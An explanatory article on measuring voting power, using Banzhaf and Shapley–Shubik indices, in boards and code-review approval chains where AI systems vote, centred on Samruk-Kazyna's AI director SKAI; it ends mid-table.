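# Measuring the human share of power in committees and approval chains with AI votes

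## Why counting seats does not measure power

A voting power index measures how often one member's vote decides the outcome. Researchers compute it from the voting rules alone, ignoring what members want and how they have voted. They usually apply it to the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council, the US Electoral College and the governing board of the International Monetary Fund, where the voters are people or government delegates. Some committees and approval chains now also include an AI system that votes or can block a decision. For these bodies, an index might show how much of the decision-making people still do.

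### AI systems with a vote

AI votes are still rare on company boards. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers, who knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote but calls the practice "very uncommon". Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has one such board, where an AI system called SKAI has had a vote alongside seven people since the fund announced it in *First in the Region* (2025). Birchall also cites a survey of more than 400 directors and executives in which 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should keep making. The survey comes from Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, and that is a reason for some caution about the exact percentage.

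On software teams, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, and the owners of the code can require a fixed number of approvals before anyone merges it. Since September 2026, administrators on the code-hosting site GitHub can count approvals from its AI reviewer, Copilot, toward that number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Where a team requires two approvals and turns the option on, one person and Copilot can approve a change that used to need two people. The open-source project PyTorch also lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

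In other approval chains, the AI system can only block. 龙玥's *Codex主管Tibo*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview, reports the head of OpenAI's coding tool Codex as saying that every pull request at the company goes through an AI security scan, and that nobody can merge one that the scan has flagged.

Interest in measuring the human share of power comes partly from research on AI risk. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions replace human work and judgement with machines, even if no AI system seizes power. To deal with this, they write, "we need to be able to detect and quantify it". One measure they suggest is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. They admit that measurement is hard because many of the systems involved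 have no outside reference point.

The suggested fraction also leaves open how to determine who primarily made a decision when seven people and one AI system vote on the same motion. Voting theory gives reasons to distrust the obvious method, counting seats, which would put the human share at seven eighths.

### Simple games

Theorists model a committee as a simple game, which consists of its members and a list of its winning coalitions. A winning coalition is a group that can pass a proposal if all its members vote yes. If a chair, a treasurer and an AI system have one vote each and decide by majority, the winning coalitions are the three possible pairs and the full committee. Each pair is a minimal winning coalition because it loses if either member leaves, but the full committee is not minimal because it still wins if any one member leaves.

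*Voting Power* (Napel 2017), a survey of the field, gives the conditions that such a list normally has to meet. A proposal with no support fails, a proposal with everyone's support passes, and an additional yes vote never makes a passing proposal fail. These conditions don't require the members to be human. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) applies the two main indices to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, which here choose a category by voting among themselves.

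Many bodies give some members more votes than others. The number of votes a member casts is the member's weight, and the total weight of yes votes that a proposal needs is the quota. Napel's example is a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and decide by simple majority. The largest member has more than three times the weight of the smallest, but no member can pass a proposal alone and any two can pass one together. This is therefore the same simple game as the committee with one vote each, and Napel concludes that all three members have identical voting power.

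If the 48 per cent member votes yes and the 37 per cent member votes no, the member with 15 per cent decides the outcome. Theorists call this a swing for that member and call the member pivotal. If the other two agree, the third vote changes nothing. The same is true for each of the three members, who is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree.

The quota matters as much as the weights. Suppose two people, Ana and Boris, hold 48 and 37 per cent of the votes, and an AI system holds the remaining 15. The table shows the effect of raising the quota while the weights stay the same.

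| Votes needed (per cent) | Winning coalitions | Resulting positions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | Any two members; all three | All three are equal |
| 60 | Ana and Boris; Ana and the AI system; all three | Ana has a veto; Boris and the AI system are equal |
| 70 | Ana and Boris; all three | Ana and Boris each have a veto; the AI system is a dummy |
| 90 | All three only | Each of the three has a veto |

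A member has a veto if nothing can pass without that member's yes vote. A dummy is a member who never has a swing. The AI system holds 15 per cent of the vote in every row. Under simple majority its vote counts for as much as Ana's, at a quota of 70 it is a dummy, and at 90 it has a veto.

A dictator is a member whose yes passes a proposal and whose no defeats it, whatever the others do. No quota makes anyone a dictator with the weights in the table, because any quota low enough for Ana to pass a proposal alone also lets Boris and the AI system pass one against her. But if Ana buys 7 points from Boris, the weights become 55, 30 and 15, and she is a dictator under simple majority. Boris and the AI system are then dummies, although together they hold 45 per cent of the votes.

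A participant can hold a veto without casting a formal vote. Suppose a company merges a code change once it has passed an AI security scan and at least one of two engineers has approved it. The winning coalitions are the scan with either engineer, and all three together. These are the same coalitions as in the second row of the table, with the scan in Ana's place. People fill two of the three positions, but only the AI system has a veto.

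Some voting rules with vetoes can be expressed as weights and a quota. A resolution in the UN Security Council needs nine yes votes from the fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel reproduces this rule by giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and each of the other ten a weight of 1, with a quota of 39. The permanent members together have 35, so they need four more votes to reach the quota. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members reach only 38. Other rules, such as the federal legislative system of the United States with its two chambers and a president, can't be expressed with any set of weights. For these, the analyst has to work directly from the winning coalitions.

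### Luxembourg in 1958

In 1958, the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, began work with six member countries, whose ministers cast weighted votes in its Council on proposals from the European Commission. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, call this system a "textbook design failure" because Luxembourg was a dummy, meaning its vote could never change the outcome.

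Luxembourg's single vote can change the result only if the other yes votes add up to 11, one short of the quota. The other five countries have weights of 4 or 2, and even numbers never add up to 11, so Luxembourg has no swing in any of the 32 ways the others can divide into yes and no. A proposal passed if the three large countries backed it, or if two of them did together with both Belgium and the Netherlands, however Luxembourg voted.

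Luxembourg looked well represented on paper, although its vote was worthless. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* notes that West Germany had about 160 times Luxembourg's population but only 4 times its votes, so Luxembourg had some forty times as many votes per inhabitant. Luxembourg also had one of the six seats (17 per cent) and 6 per cent of the votes.

A quota one vote lower or higher would have given Luxembourg some voting power. With a quota of 11, Luxembourg is pivotal whenever two large countries and one of the middle-sized ones vote yes and the rest vote no, which happens in 6 of the 32 divisions. With a quota of 13, it is pivotal in 4 of them. Its weight is 1 in all three cases. These counts cover only the vote. Luxembourg's minister could still try to persuade the others, and we can't tell from the voting rule how well that went.

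A member can hold a substantial share of the votes and still have no power. Lumen Learning's textbook unit *Weighted Voting* includes an exercise on the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, where Hempstead's two representatives had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. A majority of the 115 votes was 58. Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes together, while any one of them had at most 56 even with the support of all the smaller members. North Hempstead was therefore a dummy, a member whose vote could never change the outcome, despite holding 18 per cent of the votes.

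### Where the indices come from

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the two best-known indices of voting power to three separate efforts. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British researcher in genetics and psychiatry, asked how much voting power each nation should have in a world assembly. In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik took Shapley's method for valuing a player's position in a game with coalitions and applied it to committees. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of Penrose's idea while arguing about whether weighted voting could satisfy the American principle of "one person, one vote". The Nassau County board was one of the bodies Banzhaf criticized. The indices are therefore called Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik. Both count the cases in which a member is pivotal, but their inventors had different kinds of power in mind.

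### Judging a rule in advance

All of these authors worked a priori, meaning they judged members' power from the decision rule and ignored preferences, alliances and voting records. Napel acknowledges that such a score may be of little help in predicting any particular vote, where friendships, rhetorical skill and shared interests can outweigh the rule. But people can use it to compare the roles that a rule assigns, find out who gains and who loses when the rule changes, and design rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which side of future disputes they will be on.

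Sometimes power has to be estimated from the voting rule because there is no voting record to analyse. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) examines how voting power in the EU Council would shift if the Western Balkan countries and three further candidates joined. Those countries have never voted in the Council.

A board considering giving an AI system a vote likewise has no history of the system's votes. Even after some years, that history may be a poor guide, since the supplier can replace the model with a new version that votes differently. A score that depends only on the voting rule does not change when the model is replaced, and the board can calculate it before appointing the system.

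Penrose's and Banzhaf's measures of voting power depend on an assumption about how the other members vote. Penrose assumed that they vote at random, though he conceded that this "does not correspond closely with the facts as usually understood". He argued that nobody can easily predict an elected representative's future decisions, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. For similar reasons, Banzhaf treated every combination of votes as equally likely, and he distinguished the power inherent in a rule from the power that members actually have.

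A group's share of the seats can differ greatly from its share of the power. Felsenthal and Machover describe the concerns of Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. Martin feared that each state's members of the House of Representatives would always vote together, and that the large states would then have more power than their numbers justified. He tried to measure this, rather crudely, in a pamphlet the following year. Felsenthal and Machover have since redone the calculation and found almost no distortion. If the states had voted as blocs, each state's power would have been very nearly proportional to its number of representatives. In practice, the states did not vote as blocs. Party, region and economic interest divided the House much more than state borders did.

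## Writing down the real decision rule

Few charters list the winning coalitions that a simple game requires. They contain clauses about elections, meetings and ballots, and the country's company law fills the gaps. To turn these clauses into a game, an analyst has to settle details such as what happens when a member is absent, and some of these details change who can decide. Nearly all of them come up in the case of Samruk-Kazyna's board. The fund managed about $88 billion of state assets at the end of 2025, including oil, uranium and railway companies, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*.

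### Who counts as a voter

The Government of Kazakhstan owns all of the fund's shares and elects its directors. SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025, one day after Kanat Sharlapayev, a human director, left. SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the fund has loaded SKAI with every board document since 2008, and it can produce a recommendation or decision on each agenda item. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine*, reports that SKAI may vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

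There is less evidence of how SKAI has voted. Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account of that meeting mentions SKAI's voting rights but no votes, and describes only its report on purchases from domestic producers. Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* (2003) requires the minutes of a meeting to record each director's vote on each item, so the fund should have a record of how SKAI voted.

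The number of voters has changed often. The following table is based on the dates directors joined and left, as listed in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*.

| Period | People | SKAI | Majority if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April to 25 September 2025 | 7 | No | 4 of 7 |
| 26 September to 19 December 2025 | 6 | Yes | 4 of 7 |
| 20 December 2025 to 25 March 2026 | 7 | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| 26 March to 23 April 2026 | 6 | Yes | 4 of 7 |
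| From 24 April 2026 | 7 | Yes | 5 of 8 |

Published lists of a board's members sometimes differ. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange, puts the board at "eight people", including SKAI, after the April election. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft prospectus that the fund's railway company filed in Hong Kong in 2026, lists seven and leaves out Nurlan Baibazarov, who joined in April. An analyst who relied on the prospectus would write down the wrong quota.

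The April list may be out of date. On 11 November 2026 Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who also sat on the board. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reported the choice of a successor on 1 December. The Government appoints the chief executive and elects directors under separate powers, so a new chief executive does not automatically take over the old one's board vote. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the state is preparing another overhaul of the fund.

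SKAI's seat may also be unlawful. Under Article 54 of the company law, only an individual may be a director, and directors may not transfer their functions to anyone else. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. The fund relies on its own statute, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012). In a reply to an association of minority shareholders, the fund cited Article 8, under which the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder.

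Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this defence. The fund's statute keeps company law in force unless it provides otherwise, and Article 8 specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible. Ospanov points out that, on the fund's reading, one could also ask whether the Government may elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's domestic law does not allow.

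Kazakhstan amended Article 8 in January 2026 to also require the board to use an AI system in its activities. That gives the fund some support, but a board could comply by consulting an AI adviser that has no vote. The new sentence does not make the system a director or mention the rule about individuals. In the Hong Kong prospectus, the railway company describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis". *Summary of the Constitution of the Company*, in the same prospectus, sets out the railway company's own charter, under which only individuals may be directors.

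A court might strike out SKAI's vote, so it makes sense to write down two games, one with SKAI and one without, and check whether any result depends on the choice. Article 58 of the company law lets a director challenge a board decision if they missed the meeting or voted against it, and lets a shareholder challenge a decision that harms their rights or the company's interests. The fund's only shareholder is the Government, which appointed SKAI and can remove any director who sues. A successful challenge therefore looks unlikely, even though the legal argument against SKAI's seat is strong. Ospanov nevertheless advises investors who do business with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision.

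SKAI also can't vote without human help. Ospanov notes that people upload its documents, configure its part in meetings and would have to sign its ballot if the board voted by post, and suggests that a court might see this as the transfer of functions that Article 54 forbids. The measurement depends on how much these people can influence SKAI's answer. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will set SKAI's prompts and that the public will never learn their wording. If the person who writes the prompt can predict and steer the result, that person controls a vote. If that person is also a director, the game has one member with two votes and no AI member.

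An AI system that attends meetings without a vote is not a player in the voting game, so adding or removing it leaves every winning coalition unchanged. In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a non-voting board observer position for an AI system called Aiden Insight, which follows the discussion, picks out themes and offers data and proposals. Its advice may still change how the directors vote, but that influence has to be measured separately.

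The decision rule is harder to determine in the oldest example. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. Fergana News reported eleven years later that VITAL had the right to vote on investment decisions alongside the other members, but the report doesn't establish what happened when VITAL disagreed. If the directors could outvote it, VITAL was an ordinary member. If they had agreed to make no investment without its support, it had a veto, and if they only consulted it, it was an adviser. Only the firm's own resolutions could show which of these rules it used.

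### Weights, quota and the casting vote

Under Article 58, each director has one vote, and decisions need a simple majority of the directors attending unless the law or the company's charter says otherwise. Samruk-Kazyna's *Committees of the Board of Directors*, from its 2024 annual report, confirms that its board decides by simple majority. Each member therefore has a weight of 1, and the quota is 5 when all eight attend.

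One board can have more than one quota. The company law requires a charter to list any issues that need a qualified majority, which it defines as at least three quarters. On a board of eight that means six votes, so three opponents can block a motion, compared with four under a simple majority. An analyst should write a separate game for each class of decision, because an average across classes would not accurately describe any of them.

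A board of eight can split 4–4. Article 58 allows, but does not require, a charter to give the chair the deciding vote in a tie. The phrase "simple majority" in the fund's annual report fits either arrangement, so only the charter can settle whether the chair, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, has that vote.

Passing a motion takes any five of the eight members, but if the chair has a casting vote, four are enough when the chair is one of them. Giving the chair a weight of 2 and the other seven members a weight of 1 each, with the quota still at 5, produces the same winning coalitions. The chair and three others then reach 5, while four members without the chair reach only 4. Eight members can divide into yes and no in 256 ways. A motion passes in 93 of them under plain majority and in 128 with the casting vote, because the chair is on the yes side in 35 of the 70 possible ties.

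SKAI's position also depends on this clause. Suppose that all eight members vote and the chair has no casting vote. Even if SKAI votes yes, a motion needs the votes of four of the seven human directors, which is already a majority of them. SKAI therefore can't carry a motion that most of them oppose, and every passed motion would still stand if a court struck out SKAI's vote. SKAI changes the outcome only by voting no when the human directors are 4–3 in favour, which produces a tie and defeats the motion.

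If the chair has a casting vote, the chair, two other people and SKAI can pass a motion against the remaining four people. If a court then removed SKAI's vote, the motion would fail 3–4. A casting-vote clause in the charter therefore increases the legal risk for investors, at least when everyone attends.

Some boards may give an AI system the casting vote. Birchall cites Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, who says boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate during discussions, a job that usually falls to the chair. Suppose eight people vote and an AI system decides only when they split 4–4. A motion passes with the votes of at least five people, or of four people and the AI system. These are exactly the winning coalitions of a board with nine equal members and a quota of 5, so the AI system has the same formal power as each person, even though the board might think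 of its role as smaller than full membership.

### Quorum, absence and abstention

The fund's board met 21 times in 2025 and considered 79 matters, so some directors probably missed some meetings. A quorum is the smallest attendance at which a meeting can take decisions. Under Article 58, a company's charter sets the quorum, which must be at least half of the directors. Decisions need a majority of those attending, so the number of votes needed falls when directors are absent. The table assumes that SKAI attends every meeting and lawfully counts as a member, and that the chair has no casting vote.

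| Attending | Yes votes needed | People needed if SKAI votes yes | People needed if SKAI votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people and SKAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 people and SKAI | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 people and SKAI | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 people and SKAI | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 people and SKAI | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The effect of SKAI's vote depends on whether an odd or even number of people attend. When the number is odd, SKAI can only block a motion, by turning a human majority of one into a tie. When it is even, SKAI can only help a motion pass, by adding a yes to a tied human vote. If one person is missing from an odd-numbered group, SKAI can therefore no longer block a motion but can cast the deciding vote for it. The board had six people in autumn 2025, so with all of them present SKAI could only help a motion pass.

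The last row depends on the legal dispute. If SKAI is one of eight directors, three people and SKAI can form a quorum, and two of those people can pass a decision with SKAI's support. If SKAI is not a lawful director, the board has seven members and needs at least four people to meet. Ospanov raises the same problem for votes by post, which are valid only if enough ballots arrive in time.

Directors of the fund also do not vote on matters where they have a conflict of interest, and the minutes record this. The analyst has to find out whether a conflicted director still counts as attending. If all eight members attend and one may not vote, the quota is five of the seven remaining votes if that director counts, and four if not. It is also unclear what a conflict would mean for SKAI, which runs on the computers of Kazakhtelecom, a company the board can make decisions about.

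The analyst also has to decide how to treat abstentions, because a simple game allows only yes and no. If the rule requires a majority of those attending, an abstention has the same effect as a no and can be entered as one. If the rule requires a majority of the votes cast, an abstention can lower the number of yes votes needed. Suppose eight members attend, four vote yes, two vote no and two abstain. The motion fails under the first rule and passes under the second. To model the second rule, the analyst needs a game in which each member has three options.

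The English translation of Article 58 suggests that a decision needs a majority of those attending. Human directors have a reason to vote for or against, because Article 63 of the company law treats abstention on a major transaction as a form of inaction, for which an official can be liable. SKAI can't be liable, but it won't abstain either if it produces a decision on every agenda item, as the fund says it can.

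### When nobody acts

In most committees, nothing changes if too few people vote. For example, when the fund's board votes by post, it makes no decision unless the ballots that arrive on time make up a quorum.

Approval chains differ in how they treat silence. One purchasing system might give a manager 24 hours to object after an AI system approves an order, while another requires both to sign. In both systems an order goes ahead only if neither refuses, so the two rules have the same winning coalition and a power index gives the manager the same score. But if the manager is on holiday, the order goes through under the first rule and stops under the second. The list of winning coalitions does not show this difference, so the analyst should record separately what silence counts as, for the people and for the AI system.

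### Who can overrule the board or replace its members

Some board decisions also need approval from outside the board. When the fund sells part of one of its companies on the stock market, the Government must approve the board's decisions on the price and number of shares. A winning coalition for these decisions is therefore enough directors plus the Government, while an ordinary decision needs only enough directors. Kazakh companies can also have a "golden share", whose owner can veto decisions on issues listed in the charter.

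The Government can also change who votes, because the sovereign wealth fund law lets it elect directors and end their terms early. The board's membership changed seven times between February 2025 and April 2026. If the Government loses a vote, it can replace enough directors to win the same vote later. Bektenov takes part at both levels, as head of the Government and chair of the board.

One could therefore argue that the real game has only one player, the Government. Given enough time, it is a dictator in the technical sense, and all eight directors, including SKAI, are dummies. On this view the AI vote takes no power from people, because ministers can remove it whenever they like.

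The argument is right about who has the final say, but it would also make every board with a controlling shareholder powerless, although such boards take many decisions that their owners never look at. Replacing a director takes time and attracts attention, and the Government first has to notice a decision it dislikes. The eight-member game is the better model for a typical agenda item, but the Government is the only voter on whether SKAI should keep its seat. An analyst should state which of these decisions a score applies to.

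An AI member adds another way to replace a voter. When Baibazarov joined the board, the Government took a formal decision and the stock exchange published a notice. If the fund's engineers install a new version of SKAI's model or change its instructions, the list of directors stays the same. Whoever can make these changes has power similar to the Government's power over directors.

### What to record

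If a clause is missing or disputed, the analyst should write one game for each plausible reading and keep them all until the documents show which reading is correct. A usable record covers the following points.

- The date to which the rule applies, and the law, charter clause or resolution behind each entry.
- Every member with a vote or a veto, with observers and advisers on a separate list.
- For each AI member, the legal basis of its seat, any dispute about it, and who could bring a challenge.
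- Who chooses the AI system's model and instructions, and who signs its ballot.
- The weight of each vote, and the quota for each class of decision.
- Whether the quota is a share of all members, of those attending or of the votes cast.
- Who decides a tie, and who presides when the chair is away.
- The quorum, whether the AI system counts toward it, and how conflicts of interest affect both quorum and quota.
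- What an abstention counts as, and whether the AI system can abstain.
- What happens if a deadline passes and nobody has acted.
- Who can overturn a decision, who can appoint or remove members, and how long each of these takes.

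## Power as influence or power as a prize

Once the voting rule is written down, the analyst has to decide what a power score should mean, and this choice changes the scores. Suppose a committee has one person with 2 votes and two AI systems with 1 vote each, and a proposal needs 3 votes to pass. The person has a veto but can't pass anything without at least one of the AI systems.

The person is pivotal in three of the four ways the AI systems can vote, all except when both vote no. Each AI system is pivotal only when the person votes yes and the other AI system votes no, which is one of the four ways those two can vote. The Penrose–Banzhaf measures are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which is 60 per cent for the person. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the analyst lists all six orders in which the three members could vote yes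 and notes whose vote first brings the total to 3. It is the person's vote in four of the six orders, so the person's index is 66.7 per cent.

The rule is the same in both calculations, so the gap comes from the two ideas of power behind the indices.

### Coleman's objection

The Shapley–Shubik index comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can make binding agreements and share what they gain together. Game theorists usually read Shapley's 1953 formula as the share of a joint gain that each player can expect. To apply it to committees, Shapley and Shubik set the gain at 1 and awarded it to any group large enough to pass a proposal. Shapley later wrote that "the acquisition of power is the payoff" for the winners of a vote.

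In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman objected that committees seldom have spoils to divide. In a passage that Felsenthal and Machover quote, he says the usual problem is "controlling the action of the collectivity", which means deciding whether the body will act. The action has its own consequences for each member, and the winners can't rearrange them. If a board approves a new railway line, the directors who voted against it get the line too.

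Coleman had worked out an alternative three years earlier. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) counted every possible group of voters once, regardless of the order in which they vote. Coleman later divided a member's power into the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. Most researchers ignored the criticism, which Felsenthal and Machover attribute partly to a mistaken belief that Coleman had merely repeated Banzhaf's work.

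In 1998 Felsenthal and Machover, together with William Zwicker, named the two ideas I-power and P-power. I-power, or power as influence, is a member's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. P-power, or power as a prize, is the share a member can expect of a fixed gain that the winning side divides. Felsenthal and Machover had themselves confused the two in 1995, when they concluded that the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable one. They changed their minds three years later.

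### What the voters are after

Measuring power as influence assumes that voters care about the policy. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, call such voters policy-seeking. Each one judges a proposal on its merits and votes accordingly, whatever the quota and whatever the others may do. Nobody bargains, so the score makes as much sense under a secret ballot as under an open one. A winning coalition is the set of members who happened to vote yes.

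P-power assumes that members want to be on the winning side because the winners share a gain. They negotiate the split before the vote, and a member who gets nothing under the agreement has no reason to vote yes. The winners must be able to exclude the losers from the gain. The ballot must also be open, because nobody could distribute the shares without knowing who voted for the proposal. Parties that form a majority in parliament and divide the ministries among themselves come close to this description.

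### Why influence does not add up

If one member gets more of a fixed-size prize, the others get less. Influence doesn't work this way, because several members can be pivotal in the same vote. The table lists all eight ways the committee of one person and two AI systems, A and B, can vote.

| Person | A | B | Result | Who is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | Person |
| Yes | Yes | No | Passes | Person and A |
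| Yes | No | Yes | Passes | Person and B |
| Yes | No | No | Fails | A and B |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Person |
| No | Yes | No | Fails | Person |
| No | No | Yes | Fails | Person |
| No | No | No | Fails | Nobody |

The last column has ten entries for eight votes, so the total of 1.25 is the average number of pivotal members per vote. It isn't an amount of power that the members divide among themselves, and it would differ under another rule.

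Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, compares two committees of seven equal members. If all seven must agree, a member is pivotal only when the other six vote yes, which happens in 1 of 64 cases. Under simple majority, a member is pivotal when the other six split 3–3, which happens in 20 of 64. Each member's influence rises from 1/64 to 5/16, but their share of the total and their Shapley–Shubik index are one seventh under both rules. Machover likens this to two populations with the same distribution of wealth, one far richer than the other. More influence isn't always welcome. A member who expects to be on the losing side most of the time will prefer unanimity, an attitude Machover names after Margaret Thatcher because of her stance in Europe.

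Shares can even move in the opposite direction from influence. Suppose three people must all agree before a proposal passes, and an AI system attends without a vote. Each person is pivotal in 1 of 4 cases and holds a third of the power. The committee then gives the AI system a vote and leaves the quota at 3. Now each person is pivotal in 3 of 8 cases but holds only a quarter of the power. Felsenthal and Machover use these two voting rules, without the AI system, to show why one can't compare rules by their normalised scores. An organisation that published only the shares would report that its people had lost power, when each of them now decides the outcome more often. (Each has also lost a veto, which neither the share nor the swing probability reveals.)

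This confusion has affected arguments about real institutions. In 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis pointed out that four Mediterranean governments in the EU Council had normalised Banzhaf scores adding up to about 0.32, but would score only 0.247 if they voted as a bloc. They asked why the governments would ever form one. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the bloc would be pivotal with a probability of 0.355, more than the 0.325 the four governments' separate probabilities add up to. The bloc's normalised score is lower only because other countries would also become pivotal more often. Garrett and Tsebelis would have had a good point if the governments were dividing a fixed sum. Felsenthal and Machover also warn against reading much into the 0.325. More than one of the four governments can be pivotal in the same vote, so the sum isn't the probability of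 any event.

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to using power indices to explain the outputs of AI models, lists the Banzhaf index as violating "efficiency", the requirement that the scores add up to the value of the whole group. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs has reason to require efficiency, but a committee has no total value to divide unless its members are sharing a prize.

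### When the voter is an AI system

An AI system has influence if its vote can change the outcome. The calculation uses only the winning coalitions, so the score does not depend on whether the system has goals or understands the motion. But the score measures the seat's influence, and with a system like SKAI, the person who writes the prompts may be the one using that influence.

P-power requires somebody to collect the winnings. An AI system has no legal personality and can't own its share, so in practice the money would go to its owner, to its vendor or to nobody. Who collects it changes the figures for the committee of one person and two AI systems. If two separate companies own the AI systems, collect their winnings and control their votes, the Shapley–Shubik index applies unchanged and the person can expect two thirds of the gain. If one company controls both, the person and the company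 each have a veto, and the person's share falls to a half. If the person owns both systems, the person gets everything. If nobody collects, the AI systems have no reason to bargain, and the person keeps the whole gain whenever at least one of them votes yes.

In all of these cases the money ends up with people, either the committee's human member or the owners of a company. P-power therefore measures how a gain is split among different people. It would distinguish people's share from machines' only if an AI system could keep and spend its winnings itself. This is a strong reason to start from influence when measuring how much of the deciding people still do.

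Even an AI system with an owner may not get the payment that the index predicts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) discusses a game in which the Shapley value, the general formula behind the Shapley–Shubik index, gives three players 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same shares as in this committee. This division is outside the core, the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by acting alone. The paper warns that in systems of several AI agents, paying each agent for its average contribution rewards agents whose participation is unnecessary, while paying by bargaining power leaves interchangeable agents with nothing. The two AI systems on the committee are interchangeable, so the person, who needs only one of them, can take the cheaper offer.

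### Approving and dividing

Influence is the right notion of power for a committee that approves or rejects proposals. When engineers and an AI reviewer decide whether to merge a code change, the change works or fails for everyone who uses the program, and the approvers have nothing to divide among themselves. Most decisions of Samruk-Kazyna's board are of this kind. The fund's profits belong to the Government, and its conflict-of-interest rule is meant to stop directors from voting themselves a prize.

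The prize notion fits a body whose members divide a budget and each keep what they win. For example, a company's departments might each send an AI agent to negotiate over next year's spending. The departments receive the money, so the index clearly describes their shares. Some bodies need both notions. The EU Council passes regulations that apply in all member countries, and it also helps settle a budget from which each country receives a different amount.

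### Do the prize scores match what members receive?

Researchers can compare the power indices with EU budget spending because the amount each country receives is public. Kauppi, Widgren and Carrillo (2004), in *What determines EU decision making*, analysed countries' shares from 1976 to 2001 and tested whether voting power explained them better than need, meaning the EU's declared aims of supporting farming and poorer members. They attributed at least 60 per cent of the spending to power politics, and as much as 90 per cent when they used power measures that allow countries to have similar preferences and cooperate.

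Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2015), in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, extended the data to 2012, for a total of 575 observations, and found a smaller effect. In a simple regression that also included farm output and income per head, an extra percentage point on the Shapley–Shubik index was associated with about 0.55 percentage points more of the budget. Statistical models better suited to shares reduced this to between 0.35 and 0.43. When they measured power by the nucleolus, the division that makes the worst-treated group's complaint as small as possible, the effect fell to 0.22 in the simple regression and 0.13 to 0.16 in the other models.

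Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus for budgets, and their theoretical example is the same game as the committee of one person and two AI systems. The nucleolus gives everything to the member with the veto, because the other two undercut each other until neither gets anything. But it can look too harsh. For 1973 to 1985, it gives Belgium and the Netherlands zero, although both could swing a vote.

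These studies support the view that voting power affects who gets the money, but they are less useful for choosing an index. The Shapley–Shubik index and the nucleolus fitted the data about equally well once the models allowed for the EU's enlargements. The Banzhaf index explained a similar amount of the variation, although many of the other variables lost significance when it was used. Large countries also have more votes and more farms and regions to support, so some of the apparent effect of power may be an effect of size.

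A laboratory experiment removes that problem. Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, had 160 students at the University of Nottingham bargain over 120 points in groups of three or four. Anyone could propose a division, and the first proposal to gain enough votes took effect. The students played ten rounds with changing partners and votes, and received cash for their points. All 480 games ended in agreement. One of the three voting rules gave the members 3, 2 and 2 votes with a quota of 5. The player with 3 votes therefore had a veto but needed one of the others to pass a proposal, which is the same position as the person on the committee with two AI systems. The table shows what three theories predict for this player and what the player earned on average.

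| Votes and quota | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Nucleolus | Earned, all rounds | Earned, last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
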